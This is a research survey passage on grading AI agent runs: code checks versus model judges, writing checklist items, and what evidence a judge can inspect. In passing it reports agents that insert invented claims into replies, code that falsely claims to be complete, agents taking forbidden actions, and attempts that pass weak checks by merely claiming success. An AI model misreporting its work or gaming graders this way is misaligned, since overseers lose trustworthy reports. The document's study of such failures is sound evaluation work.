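*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest direct comparison between grading by code and grading by a model judge. Its benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with about seven items per task. For 120 finished runs, it compares how people, programs and a model judge answered the same items.

| Agreement with people | Programs | Model judge |
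|---|---|---|
| On items | 97.3% | 92.2% |
| On task verdicts | 113 of 120 | 95 of 120 |

The gap was 5 percentage points on items but 15 on tasks, because one wrong answer can reverse a task verdict. The difference is too large to attribute to chance. Even if the programs' 7 errors and the judge's 25 had no runs in common, two equally good graders would produce a split this uneven only about one time in 500.

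Wei and colleagues attribute the gap to small details on crowded screens. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two neighbouring cells but typed both words into one. The two results look nearly the same in a screenshot, but a program that reads the workbook can tell them apart. In terminal tasks, the decisive error message may have scrolled out of view.

The programs could read the application's data, but the judge had only the trace and screenshots, so the comparison reflects this difference in access as well as the choice between code and a model. A judge that could open the workbook might have caught the spreadsheet error too.

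The programs also went through many repairs. An agent wrote them, tested them on the live applications, and then carried out easy and medium tasks. A model judge graded these runs item by item. When the judge and a program disagreed and the program was at fault, the system repaired it. They disagreed in 159 of 450 runs. The program was wrong in 76 of those, and the repairs fixed 68.

In one case, an agent correctly tagged three photographs, but the program failed four of the ten items because it looked for the tags in a database file where the application no longer stored them. The search produced an error, which the program counted as an unmet item.

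These repairs raised the programs' agreement with people on the 120 runs from 85.2% to 94.1%. Before the repairs, the programs matched people on about 102 runs, only seven more than the judge did, so most of their final lead came from debugging against a model judge's answers. The 120 runs may not have been fully separate from that debugging, since Wei and colleagues also applied the repair procedure to some finished benchmark tasks.

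They also excluded 17 tasks with requirements that code couldn't check reliably, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes. So the comparison shows that well-tested code did better on requirements that suited code, but not how the two compare on other requirements.

### Having a model write the checks

If writing and repairing checks by hand takes too long, a model can write them, as one did for OpenComputer. Zhang and colleagues built Veritas to make such checks neither too lenient nor too strict. It gives a coding agent the task and the starting environment, but no reference solution or finished attempts, and the agent must write a program that will later pass or fail other agents' work.

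Veritas adds three things to an ordinary coding agent:

- A list of the evidence available at grading time. If the final state can settle a requirement, the agent's own messages cannot overrule it, and if no evidence can settle it, the program must leave it unchecked.
- A searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline operations, for obligations that the task doesn't spell out. The coding agent uses it only when the program will see the trace.
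- Nine short rules for writing checks. For example, an attempt that merely claims success must fail, and each comparison should be as loose as it can be while still separating right from wrong.

One task is to produce a method that locates damage on a plate from ultrasonic signals. The environment contains a placeholder that always returns the centre of the plate. A program written without Veritas checked only that the result was a valid point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. The Veritas program simulated damage at three known points and required a result within 3 cm of each. The placeholder failed, and the reference solution passed.

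The researchers removed the official verdicts they had found to be wrong, then measured how well the generated programs agreed with the rest. The table gives Cohen's kappa, with a missing verdict counted as an error. All the systems used the same underlying model.

| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of seven other coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.69 |
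| Terminal-Bench | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but its lead is small. Two runs of Claude Code, the strongest competitor on τ²-bench, differed by 0.08. Zhang and colleagues also designed Veritas using the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks in the table, so the other two benchmarks are the fairer test. With GPT-5.6-sol as the underlying model, OpenAI's coding agent did better than Veritas on the three benchmarks where the researchers could compare them.

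The programs were still much too strict. On Terminal-Bench they rejected 97% of do-nothing attempts but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. More checks can make this worse. When the researchers removed the nine writing rules on τ²-bench, the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct work, and kappa fell from 0.79 to 0.25.

Official checks are more often too lenient than too strict. Zhang and colleagues removed one block of changes from reference solutions in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with hand-written checks. On 36 of 106 tasks, the altered solution still received full marks. In another benchmark, an evaluator for a data-processing task compared five overall counts but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

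### A rule for each requirement

A task doesn't have to use a single method throughout. Its author can choose one for each requirement:

- Use code when the final state or a log settles the requirement and the author can describe every acceptable result in advance.
- Use a judge when the evidence is available but acceptable work can take many forms.
- Use both when someone has to interpret a document to find the values but a calculation decides the answer.
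- Leave the requirement out of the verdict, and report that it is unchecked, when no available evidence could settle it.

If the company in the invoice task uses a fixed format for its files, code can grade all six items. The table shows how, and what would make a judge necessary.

| Item | Check in code | When a judge is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One row per supplier | Count the rows for each supplier name | The layout is free, or a name appears in several spellings |
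| 2. Every March invoice included | Compare each supplier's total with its invoices and look for one that explains any gap | The invoices are scans in different layouts |
| 3. Correct totals | Add up each supplier's March invoices and compare | The totals appear in a chart or in running text |
| 4. Email to the finance manager | Compare the recipient's address with the company directory | The directory doesn't make clear who holds the post |
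| 5. Emailed total matches the spreadsheet | Extract the number from the email and compare | The email contains several figures or writes the total in words |
| 6. Original invoices unchanged | Compare the files with copies saved before the run | Not needed |

For the largest supplier, the code would find a total of 7,500 in the spreadsheet and invoices adding up to 8,400 in the folder. It could then trace the 900 difference to the invoice of 31 March, which exact match on the emailed figure could not do. If the spreadsheet has no fixed layout, a judge can find the supplier's total and read the invoices, and code can still add them up.

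A code check should return one of three results: met, unmet or unable to check. If the program can't find the column of totals it expects, the agent may have left out the totals or put them elsewhere, so the item should go to a judge instead of being marked unmet. If the code ran and its comparison settles the item, a judge that has read only the agent's account should not overrule it.

Before relying on either method, the author should try it on attempts whose correct verdict is known. For the invoice task, these could include a run that did nothing, a run that missed one invoice, and two correct spreadsheets with different layouts. A check is too weak if it passes either bad run, and too strict if it fails either correct spreadsheet. If it is too strict, the author should loosen it or give the item to a judge.

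## Writing the questions

A judge answers only the questions on the checklist, so it misses any error that no item covers. Badly written items also cause errors. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe building a judge for agents that use a web browser. Over 32 rounds of changes, the judge's agreement with people rose from a kappa near zero to about 0.7, and they credit better items with roughly half of the gain. That share is a rough estimate from one project, but Bhonsle and colleagues had a similar experience when they rewrote their question generator.

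### Where the items come from

Experts can write the items by hand, but this takes a lot of work. For HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to the survey by Chen and colleagues. ExpertLongBench, which covers long professional documents, took experts more than ten hours per task. At that rate, an agent benchmark with 500 tasks would need over 5,000 hours of expert time.

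Models can write some or all of the questions. Zhou and Tan built AutoChecklist, a software library that sorts the published methods into five kinds by what the writer starts from. The table adds experts who work alone, and gives an example of an item each method might produce for the invoice task.

| Method | Starting material | Possible invoice item | Cost | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | Knowledge of the field | Does the March total include invoices dated on the last day of the month? | Hours per task | Requirements that seem too obvious to write down |
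| Direct | The task description | Does the spreadsheet have one row per supplier? | One or a few model calls | Requirements that the task implies but doesn't state |
| Contrastive | Good and bad attempts at the task | Does the largest supplier's total include the invoice of 31 March? | Several attempts, plus model calls | Errors that none of the attempts contain |
| Inductive | Collected feedback | Does each supplier appear under a single spelling of its name? | A history of feedback | Problems that nobody has complained about |
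| Deductive | Quality dimensions that experts define, such as completeness | Does the spreadsheet include every March invoice? | Some expert time for a whole set of tasks | Details peculiar to one task |
| Interactive | People and models thinking aloud as they evaluate work | Do the supplier names match those on the invoices? | Recorded sessions | Checks that people make without mentioning them |

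The direct and contrastive methods produce a new checklist for each task, while the inductive, deductive and interactive ones produce a single checklist for a whole set. A shared checklist takes less work per task, but it can't contain items specific to one task, such as a question about a particular invoice. After generating a checklist, AutoChecklist can also merge items that mean the same thing, filter out items that are too general, and test whether a model can apply each item.

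Zhou and Tan's tests, none of which involved agents, don't show which method is best. On 100 pairs of chatbot answers, the answer that people preferred scored higher in 75 cases with a direct checklist and in 70 with a contrastive checklist. Zhou and Tan then used four of the methods to grade 100 replies from authors to their peer reviewers. For all four, the correlation between a reply's checklist score and the reviewer's rating was between 0.19 and 0.27. With only 100 replies, chance could easily account for differences that small.

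### What model-written checklists leave out

The direct method takes the least work, but its items can miss what matters most. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this hurts grading, using 1,147 pairs of answers to instructions about coding, science, safety and everyday topics. For each instruction, two experts separately wrote yes/no items without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most of the final lists had four to six items. Model judges then picked the better answer in each pair.

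Seven models agreed with people on 47% to 60% of the pairs when they used items they had written themselves, and on 73% to 85% when they used the experts' items. The gap was between 22 and 28 points for every model, including the strongest. Generating more items didn't close it. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, when it worked from 32 generated checklists instead of 4. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two of the experts' items, chosen at random, but only 58.0% with its own full checklist.

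The researchers deliberately kept hard pairs, such as those in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. One judge without a checklist agreed with people on only 38.8% of them. The direct method that succeeded on 75 of Zhou and Tan's 100 pairs succeeded on 45% to 50% of these, though with different models. The correct answers were human preferences, so the experts' items may have had an advantage because they came from people. The gap is likely to be smaller for a team with plainer tasks.

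The RubricBench researchers also compared the two kinds of checklist item by item, for five generation methods.

| Method | Average number of items | Expert items recovered | Generated items that match no expert item |
|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35% | 54% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26% | 74% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40% | 76% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 54% | 69% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 48% | 73% |

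CheckEval recovered more of the experts' items than any other method, including the two that wrote similarly long lists. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its quality dimensions, which people had chosen in advance. They call items that matched none of the experts' items hallucinations, which is too strong, since an item can be reasonable even if no expert thought of it.

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) found much more overlap on InFoBench. More than half of the 274 items, 116 written by humans and 158 generated, had an equivalent on the other list. The kind of instruction may explain the difference. A request for a letter of about 250 words states its requirement, so a model only has to turn it into a question. RubricBench instructions often leave requirements unstated, such as rest breaks on a walking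 tour for elderly visitors.

In one RubricBench task, the user requests Java code that converts database queries from SQL to MongoDB and handles all cases. The experts considered this unrealistic, so their items required the answer to say so, define which queries it supported, and implement those. The model's items required the code to handle every case and to use a particular software library that the user hadn't requested. As a result, the judge rejected an honest partial solution and accepted code that falsely claimed to be complete. An agent given an impossible task could face the same problem, because a checklist that requires success will penalise an accurate report of failure.

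Comparing better and worse answers can recover much of what the direct method misses. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a method that learns which items separate the better answer from the worse one in difficult pairs. On RubricBench, one judge scored 59.0% with its own items, 82.8% with the learned items and 83.1% with the experts' items. The experts' items were still better on safety, where rare distinctions matter, such as when a model should refuse. A developer using this method on agents would need runs already sorted into better and worse, which a new task doesn't have.

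Poor checklist items can make a judge less accurate than having no items at all. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which naively generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test for judges, from 55.6% to 42.9%. They also cite evidence that rubrics from one model are consistent with each other but differ considerably from those of other models. A checklist drafted by a single model may therefore reflect that model's tendencies. Having a model draft the items and experts correct them once is cheaper than writing them all by hand. One team that did this found that the shared rubric also made human graders agree more often.

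### Rules for a usable item

Human-written items need checking too. Before building their benchmark, Peng and colleagues audited 300 items from existing benchmarks whose rubrics people had already validated, and removed about 6% as ambiguous or unverifiable. Some of the rejected items depended on taste or on information the grader didn't have, and others combined several independent conditions. The share of bad items would probably be higher if nobody had reviewed them before.

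The table applies the main rules to the invoice task.

| Rule | Poor item | Repaired item |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement | Did the agent email the finance manager and leave the invoices unchanged? | Two separate items, one for the email and one for the invoices |
| Observable in the available evidence | Did the finance manager read the email? | Does the sent-mail folder contain the email to the finance manager? |
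| Fixed reference and date | Does the spreadsheet use the most up-to-date invoices? | Does the spreadsheet cover every invoice dated 1 to 31 March that was in the folder when the run began? |
| No unrequested method | Did the agent add up the invoices with a spreadsheet formula? | Does each total equal the sum of that supplier's March invoices? |
| Clear negative | Did the agent change anything it shouldn't have? | Is every original invoice identical to the copy saved before the run? |
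| Clear condition | Did the agent report the unreadable invoices? | If the agent could not open an invoice, did it name that invoice in its report? If it opened them all, mark this item "not applicable". |

**Each question should test one requirement.** If an agent sends the email but overwrites an invoice, the compound question in the table has no useful answer. Peng and colleagues told their annotators to mark such an item as met only if every mandatory part was met. This rule makes the answer predictable, but a reader who sees "unmet" still can't tell which part failed.

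The repaired email item works only if the judge can open the sent-mail folder or a reliable record of it. The item should also be about a completed action, not a planned one. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of desktop agents, counts an item about filtering or sorting as met only if a screenshot or tool output confirms the result.

Each item needs a fixed reference to grade against. Peng and colleagues removed an item that required the "most up-to-date" information because it named no source or date. They would have kept it if the task had specified one. Items that ask for a number need a reference value and a tolerance. Peng and colleagues' annotators marked an item as unmet if the value was approximate, unless the item allowed approximation, whereas Rosset and colleagues assume that most users won't mind if an agent rounds $5.95 to $6. Two careful graders could therefore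 give opposite answers to the same item unless it states how much error is allowed.

An author can also put the correct answer into the item. Furuhashi and colleagues tested this on a request to differentiate 2*x*² + 5*x*, with an item that asked whether the answer arrived at 4*x* + 5 rather than whether it applied the right rule. Of the six ways they tried to generate checklists, the one that produced such items worked best when GPT-4o was the judge. But the author has to get the answer right. If an invoice item gave 7,500 as the correct total, the faulty run would pass and a correct one would fail.

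**No unrequested method.** Rosset and colleagues call requirements that the task never stated *phantom criteria*, and found that models often add them. An agent that adds up the invoices with a short program instead of a spreadsheet formula has still done what the company asked. The *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* benchmark corrects for such items during grading. If an item names an application or a menu path, the judge must accept another route to the same end state, provided the trace shows that the agent reached that state. Leaving the method out of the item is safer.

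When a task names a method, the question writer has to decide how much the method matters. In an example from Rosset and colleagues, a user asks the agent to book a table through one website, and the agent uses another. They assume that the user mainly wants the table. A company that requires staff to use an approved payment system would probably care more about the method.

**Negative items.** "Yes" should always mean success. If an item asks "Did the agent change any original invoices?", a program that counts "yes" answers as met will give the agent credit for changing them. Reversing the question fixes this, but the judge still has to establish that something didn't happen. Peng and colleagues told annotators not to mark an item as met merely because they saw no violation. The item should therefore name everything the judge has to search, such as every file in the folder or every message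 the agent sent.

**Conditional items.** Suppose a user asks an agent to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones. If the checklist had one item for each purchase, at least one item would fail even if the agent did exactly as told. Rosset and colleagues label such items as conditional when they write the checklist. After the agent finishes, their system checks what the shop had in stock and excludes the item that doesn't apply.

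A checklist also needs a rule for obstacles. If a login page blocks an agent that has no password, the judge in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* marks the affected item as unmet. Rosset and colleagues give credit for the agent's conduct but record separately that the user didn't get the result. Either approach can work, as long as the item makes clear whether it concerns the result or the agent's conduct.

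The author should write the checklist items before seeing the run they will grade. When Rosset and colleagues had a model write and score a checklist in a single call, it tailored the items to what the agent had done. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents, does this deliberately. It has a model write items from specific mistakes in a run, since an agent learns nothing from an item it already meets. This makes sense in training, but it would make a comparison between agents unfair, because each agent would be graded on items drawn from its own mistakes. The author can still use earlier runs to find missing items, as long as they add them before starting the runs being graded.

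### An overlap and an omission in the invoice checklist

The six invoice items each follow the rules fairly well, but the list has two faults. Items 2 and 3 overlap, because the one missing invoice means neither is met.

The overlap affects any score based on the number of items met, but not the verdict if the run must meet every item to pass. The agent made one mistake and met four items out of six. Another agent might get all the sums right but list one supplier in two rows and send the email to the wrong person. It would get the same score with two unrelated mistakes. Rosset and colleagues call the repeated penalty a *cascading error*, and the instructions in *DRACO* tell the model to drop an item if an existing one already covers the same mistake.

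The author could repair the overlap by limiting item 3 to arithmetic: "Does each total equal the sum of the invoices that the agent counted?" The faulty total would then meet item 3, because the three invoices it includes do add up to 7,500. But the judge would need to know which invoices the agent had counted, and a spreadsheet that contains only totals doesn't show this. Alternatively, the author could delete item 2, since a total that omits an invoice will be wrong unless another error cancels out the omission. But the judge could then no longer tell from a failed item 3 whether the agent had missed an invoice or added incorrectly.

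The omission is more serious. Item 4 covers the recipient of the email and item 5 compares the emailed figure with the spreadsheet, but no item covers whether the emailed total is correct. In the run with the missing invoice, item 3 happens to reveal the error. But an agent could fill in the spreadsheet correctly and then email the second-largest supplier's total. That figure also matches the spreadsheet, so the run could meet all six items even though the finance manager has the wrong number.

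A seventh item would close the gap: "Does the email give 8,400 as the March total of the largest supplier?" It would also add to the overlap, because the missing invoice would now leave three items unmet. The author should accept the extra overlap, because a different rule for combining the answers can correct the distortion in the score, but no rule can make up for a requirement that isn't on the list.

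Even a careful author can't list everything an agent might do wrong. An agent that buys a product may add a warranty the user didn't want, and the invoice agent might send the whole folder to someone outside the company. Rosset and colleagues therefore search each run separately for unrequested actions with real consequences, instead of trying to write a checklist item for each one.

### Does splitting help?

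Most of the evidence for splitting a judgement into questions comes from tests on text. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applied an early method to summaries and chatbot replies. The method starts with broad qualities such as fluency. People divide each quality into narrower parts and turn these into yes/no questions, such as whether every word in a sentence is spelled correctly. A model then adds related questions and more detailed ones, for instance about the spelling of names. Another model call removes questions that repeat others, that don't fit the quality being judged, or that could be answered "yes" without the text being better. The final score is the share of "yes" answers.

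Lee and colleagues kept people in charge of the first step because models confused qualities such as fluency and coherence. The generated questions can still overlap. For example, a response with a misspelled name fails both the general spelling question and the question about names.

The CheckEval paper used 12 judge models to compare its method with G-Eval, which has a model give a score on a numerical scale. On summaries, CheckEval's scores correlated more strongly with human ratings than G-Eval's did for all 12 models. With GPT-4o as the judge, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.50, but with GPT-4 Turbo it rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. On chatbot replies, CheckEval did better with 10 of the 12 models. Agreement between the judge models improved by 0.45 on average.

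Yes/no questions thus made the result depend less on the choice of judge, though judges can agree and still be wrong. Some of the gain may have come from the definitions people supplied, which specified more precisely what to look for.

Furuhashi and colleagues asked whether a judge needs a checklist for every case. They had each of eight models judge every case ten times without a checklist, and used one only when the ten judgements disagreed by more than a set amount. They tested six ways of generating the checklist with each model, which gave 48 combinations.

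In the first test, the judges picked the better answer in each of 885 pairs. Selective use of checklists made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations, far more than chance would produce. Six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist. In the second test, the judges scored 250 single answers from 1 to 5, and selective use made no significant difference in any combination. No method of generating checklists was best in every case.

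The second result is hard to interpret because the human scores were unreliable. The correlation between the experts' scores was 0.35 on the easier instructions and 0.52 on the harder ones. Qin and colleagues had found on the same benchmark that experts agreed more closely on yes/no questions than on such scores. A checklist might therefore produce better judgements without matching the experts' overall impressions any more closely.

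Furuhashi and colleagues' analysis of individual items supports this reading. They took the checklists that had lowered a small judge model's agreement with human scores and removed one item at a time. About 40% of the items were lowering agreement, most only slightly. The researchers read a sample of these items and considered more than 85% usable, and 77% of the usable ones matched criteria that people had written. Lower agreement with an overall score is therefore a poor reason to delete an item. It is better to check whether people and the judge give the same answer to that item.

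### What to split

Whether splitting helps also depends on what the judge splits. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave judges a question, a correct reference answer and a candidate answer. The judge had to decide whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A correct but incomplete candidate counted as partly supported. Zhang compared several ways of reaching that verdict:

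- Split the candidate into single claims and check each against the reference.
- Judge the candidate as a whole, using a short list of criteria that includes completeness.
- Split the reference into single claims and check whether the candidate covers each one.

Two of the datasets, ASQA and QAMPARI, test completeness. ASQA has ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several readings, and QAMPARI has questions with long lists of answers. For 200 questions from each dataset, the judge received one candidate that copied the reference exactly and another that contained only half of the benchmark's answers. The table shows the percentage of its verdicts that were correct.

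| Dataset and judge | Candidate split | No split | Reference split |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 |
| ASQA, GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| ASQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 |
| QAMPARI, Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| QAMPARI, GPT-4.1 | 92.8 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| QAMPARI, Gemini Flash Lite | 95.3 | 99.3 | 99.8 |

Splitting the candidate gave worse results than not splitting, for all three judges and on both datasets. On ASQA, splitting the reference scored 12.5 to 21.3 points higher than not splitting and used 28% to 29% more tokens. On QAMPARI, judging without splitting was already almost perfect, so splitting the reference used more tokens but hardly improved accuracy.

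The difference on ASQA comes mainly from the incomplete candidates. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of them when it split the candidate into claims, about 47% when it split nothing, and 87% when it split the reference. If every claim in an incomplete candidate is true, a judge that checks only those claims finds nothing wrong. A list made from the reference includes the missing claims, so the judge can see that the candidate doesn't cover them.

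The same thing would happen with the invoices. A judge that splits the agent's total finds three amounts: 2,500, 2,900 and 2,100. Each comes from a real March invoice and they add up to 7,500, so every check passes. A judge that splits the folder's contents finds four invoices and sees that the one for 900 is missing from the total. Items should therefore come from the task and its source files, not from the agent's output or report.

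The wording of Zhang's prompts doesn't seem to explain the result. The original prompt for splitting the candidate didn't mention completeness, while the prompt for the unsplit judgement did. But when Zhang added completeness to the splitting prompt and tried it on 50 ASQA candidates, Opus 4.6 scored only 78%, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the unsplit prompt. Splitting both the candidate and the reference was less accurate on ASQA than splitting the reference alone, and it used more tokens.

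Splitting the candidate into separate claims is a reasonable way to look for false statements in an agent's report, though not for missing work. A false claim appears in the candidate, so a judge that checks claims one by one has a chance to catch it. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong candidates repeat common misconceptions, splitting was at least as accurate as the unsplit judgement for all four judges Zhang tested, and significantly more accurate for two.

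Zhang tested question-answering tasks, with a reference supplied and one model call per verdict. The tests didn't include agent runs, where the judge may first have to find the reference among files and tool outputs. The incomplete candidate answers were also artificial, and splitting the reference nearly repeats the procedure that produced the correct labels.

The results depend on those labels, as a small check shows. Zhang labelled 60 of the candidates by hand and accepted nine incomplete ASQA answers as fully supported because what they said was correct. One gave the date the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment but left out that Congress had passed it earlier. Against these more lenient labels, splitting the candidate came first for all three judges and splitting the reference came last, although the methods differed by only a few answers. Whoever writes the questions therefore has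 to decide whether an incomplete answer can count as correct before choosing what to split. In the invoice task it can't, because a total that leaves out one invoice is wrong.

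## Deciding what the judge may inspect

Even a well-written checklist question is no use if the judge can't see the evidence needed to answer it. For example, a judge that sees only the agent's final response can't check whether an email went to the finance manager. Whoever sets up the grading usually lets the judge inspect the agent's final response, the full trace, a text extract of the files the agent changed, or the live environment with tools.

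### What each level of access can settle

More access usually gives the judge more evidence, but the four levels can't be strictly ranked. A trace preserves the order of the agent's actions, which a text extract loses, but an extract can show changes that are missing from the trace.

| Item | Final response | Full trace | Text extract of changed files | Live environment with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
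| Did the agent check the customer's eligibility before issuing the refund? | No | Yes | No | Only if a log records both actions |
| Did the agent send the message? | No | Usually, from the tool's output | No, unless the mail program stores messages as files | Yes |
| Does the spreadsheet calculate the total with a formula? | No | Only if the trace shows how the agent filled the cell | No, if the extract keeps only values | Yes |
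| Do the labels on the chart overlap? | No | Only if the trace includes an image | No | Yes, if the judge can view the chart |
| Are the original invoices unchanged? | No | Only if the trace shows the effect of every command | Yes, if it lists every changed file | Yes, with copies saved before the run |

A cell that shows 8,400 may contain a formula that adds up the invoices or a number the agent typed in. The two look the same until somebody corrects an invoice and the typed total stays at 8,400. *BankerToolBench* has checklist items about this difference, including one on whether a table of scenarios recalculates properly. A program that converts the workbook to text may keep the values and drop the formulas.

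A text extract has a different gap in the case of the overlooked invoice. It includes only the files the agent changed, so it contains the spreadsheet with the wrong total of 7,500 but leaves out the invoices, including the one for 900. The trace may lack that amount too. A judge can find the error if it can open the folder, or if someone adds the source files to what it reads.

The live environment shows only its final state. If the agent overwrote an invoice and later restored it, the folder would look untouched. So a judge that has to check the agent's conduct as well as the result also needs the trace or a reliable log.

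### From the reply to the trace

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured how much a judge misses when it reads only the reply. He wrote a script that handles customer-support cases correctly, then introduced one fault at a time. In one type of fault, the agent refunds an order without first checking that the customer is eligible, but the customer receives the same reply. Four of the six fault types leave the reply unchanged, and each type has 50 runs.

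The judge, a version of Qwen 2.5 small enough to run on a workstation, first received only the customer's request and the reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these four faults, and it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because the text it received was the same in both. When the same model received the full trace and an instruction to check each step, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of 100 correct ones.

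That judge then checked the reply too loosely. In another 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure but added an invented statement, such as a claim that it had also cancelled a subscription. The judge caught one wording of the statement in all eight of its runs, but caught the other three wordings only once in 42 runs. A checklist for a judge that sees the trace should therefore still include a question about whether each claim in the reply is true.

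The judge's instructions mattered as well as what it could see. In a later test, the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply. It caught every refund that skipped the eligibility check or paid the wrong amount, but it missed 44 of 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the order again instead of the refund policy.

Tests with artificial faults may overstate how much the trace helps a judge. When Qwen handled 60 support cases itself, a rule-based program found 13 failures, all cases where the agent had stopped too early. The judge with the trace flagged 6 of the 13, and the judge with only the reply flagged 11. But the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the other 47 cases, compared with 4 for the judge with the trace, so neither was reliable.

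A judge can also overlook evidence that it already has. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the full trace and the source code of the benchmark's own grader. It missed 12 of the 27 cases in which that grader had found a forbidden action. When the judge was also given logs from the services the agent had used, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The forbidden calls were already in the trace, and a program found them by comparing each call with a list of rules. For items like this, using code to check the trace works better than giving the judge more access.

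### A test set from investment banking

Dücker and colleagues compared how judges with different kinds of access graded the same finished work. They drew 24 tasks at random from the 100 in *BankerToolBench* and collected one run for each, half from Gemini 2.5 Pro and half from GLM-5. Their test set, BankerVerifierBench, contains the traces and the finished spreadsheets, slides and documents in their original formats.

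Two investment bankers independently graded each of the 2,464 items by inspecting those files. They agreed on 92.1% of the items, and a senior reviewer settled the rest and corrected mistakes.

Before designing their own judge, the researchers had a model read each checklist item and describe what a judge would have to do to answer it. A program grouped similar descriptions, and a model merged the groups into nine *capabilities*, then assigned each item to the one that fitted best. The table describes the capabilities in plainer words and gives an invoice example for each.

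| What the judge must do | Share of items | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate a figure from its inputs | 21.2% | Add up a supplier's March invoices |
| Inspect visual presentation | 16.5% | See whether the supplier names fit in their column |
| Match a stated value to its source | 16.2% | Compare an invoice number with the invoice |
| Confirm that required parts are present | 13.1% | Look for a row for each supplier |
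| Trace a value from one place to another | 9.2% | Compare the emailed total with the spreadsheet |
| Check labels and headings | 9.1% | Confirm that a column has the heading "March total" |
| Check disclosures and written reasoning | 5.2% | See whether the email mentions an unreadable invoice |
| Check dates and sequence | 5.0% | Confirm that each invoice dates from March |
| Apply accounting conventions | 4.6% | Subtract a credit note instead of adding it |

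From this list, Dücker and colleagues derived three design principles:

- **Reactive verification.** The judge chooses which files to open and which checks to run, and changes course as it learns more. Two items of the same kind may need different files, so a fixed sequence of steps won't suit every item.
- **Environment alignment.** The judge works in the agent's environment, with the same files, software and data sources, but can't change what it grades. Six of the nine capabilities depend on details that can disappear when a program converts a file to text or an image.
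- **Domain guidance.** The judge receives a separate document with conventions that the items don't state, such as whether costs should appear as negative numbers. Only two capabilities need this.

The principles are hypotheses about what a judge needs. They come from reading the items, not from watching judges fail.

### How Gandalf inspects the work

Dücker and colleagues apply the principles in Gandalf, an open-source agentic judge. Gandalf starts only after the agent has stopped. It runs under a separate user account with narrow permissions, on a temporary copy of the agent's files, and its tools can't alter the original work or the environment's data. It can therefore run code on a spreadsheet without damaging the evidence.

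The judge receives the task, the agent's final message, the guidance and the items, but not the items' weights. On the banking tasks, it also has the full trace and 15 read-only tools for data such as share prices and company filings. It uses a terminal and a file editor to investigate, then gives each item a verdict with its reasoning and the evidence it checked.

Gandalf grades about half of a task's checklist in one session, so it can reuse information from a file for many items. Batch size and the choice of model both affect its accuracy and cost.

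### Four judges on the same banking work

The researchers compared Gandalf with three existing systems:

- **AutoRubric** reads the trace but can't open the files. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, designed it to grade each item in a separate model call, so that one verdict doesn't colour the next. It must explain each verdict briefly, and it can answer "cannot assess" when the text doesn't settle an item.
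- **Archipelago** reads a text extract. It comes from Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law. It compares the files before and after the run, extracts the text of the changed ones, and grades each item in a separate call. Its judge doesn't see the trace.
- **Agent-as-a-Judge**, the system that Zhuge and colleagues built for DevAI, can find and read files, but it follows a planned workflow.

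All four used Gemini 3 Flash for the results in this table. The cost covers model calls for grading all 24 tasks once.

| Judge | Main evidence | Wrong verdicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Original files, trace and data tools | 9.2% | $9.81 |
| Archipelago | Text extract of changed files | 10.3% | $46.73 |
| AutoRubric | Trace | 11.1% | $80.92 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, read through its own tools | 18.5% | $53.25 |

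Gandalf's unmet F1 was 0.864 and Archipelago's was 0.852, a difference that chance could explain. Gandalf's clearer advantage is that it costs about a fifth as much, even without counting Archipelago's text extraction. A judge that grades items one by one has to reread the same evidence for each item, and AutoRubric's judge rereads the whole trace. With the more expensive GPT-5.4, a single task cost $189, and the researchers stopped the test.

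Judges with more access didn't always make fewer errors. Agent-as-a-Judge could open the files but made the most errors, while AutoRubric's error rate was close to Gandalf's without opening any. A trace often records the agent writing a value or creating a section, so a judge can infer what the file contains. AutoRubric was wrong on 5.9% of the items about stated values and 7.0% of those about required parts. Its error rate rose to 17.0% on visual presentation and 16.2% on accounting conventions, where the answer depends more on the finished file.

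Gandalf was hardly better than Archipelago on visual presentation, getting 16.1% wrong compared with 16.2%. A judge with access to a slide doesn't necessarily look at it as a person would. With a terminal and a file editor, the judge may find it easier to read a font setting than to notice that two labels overlap.

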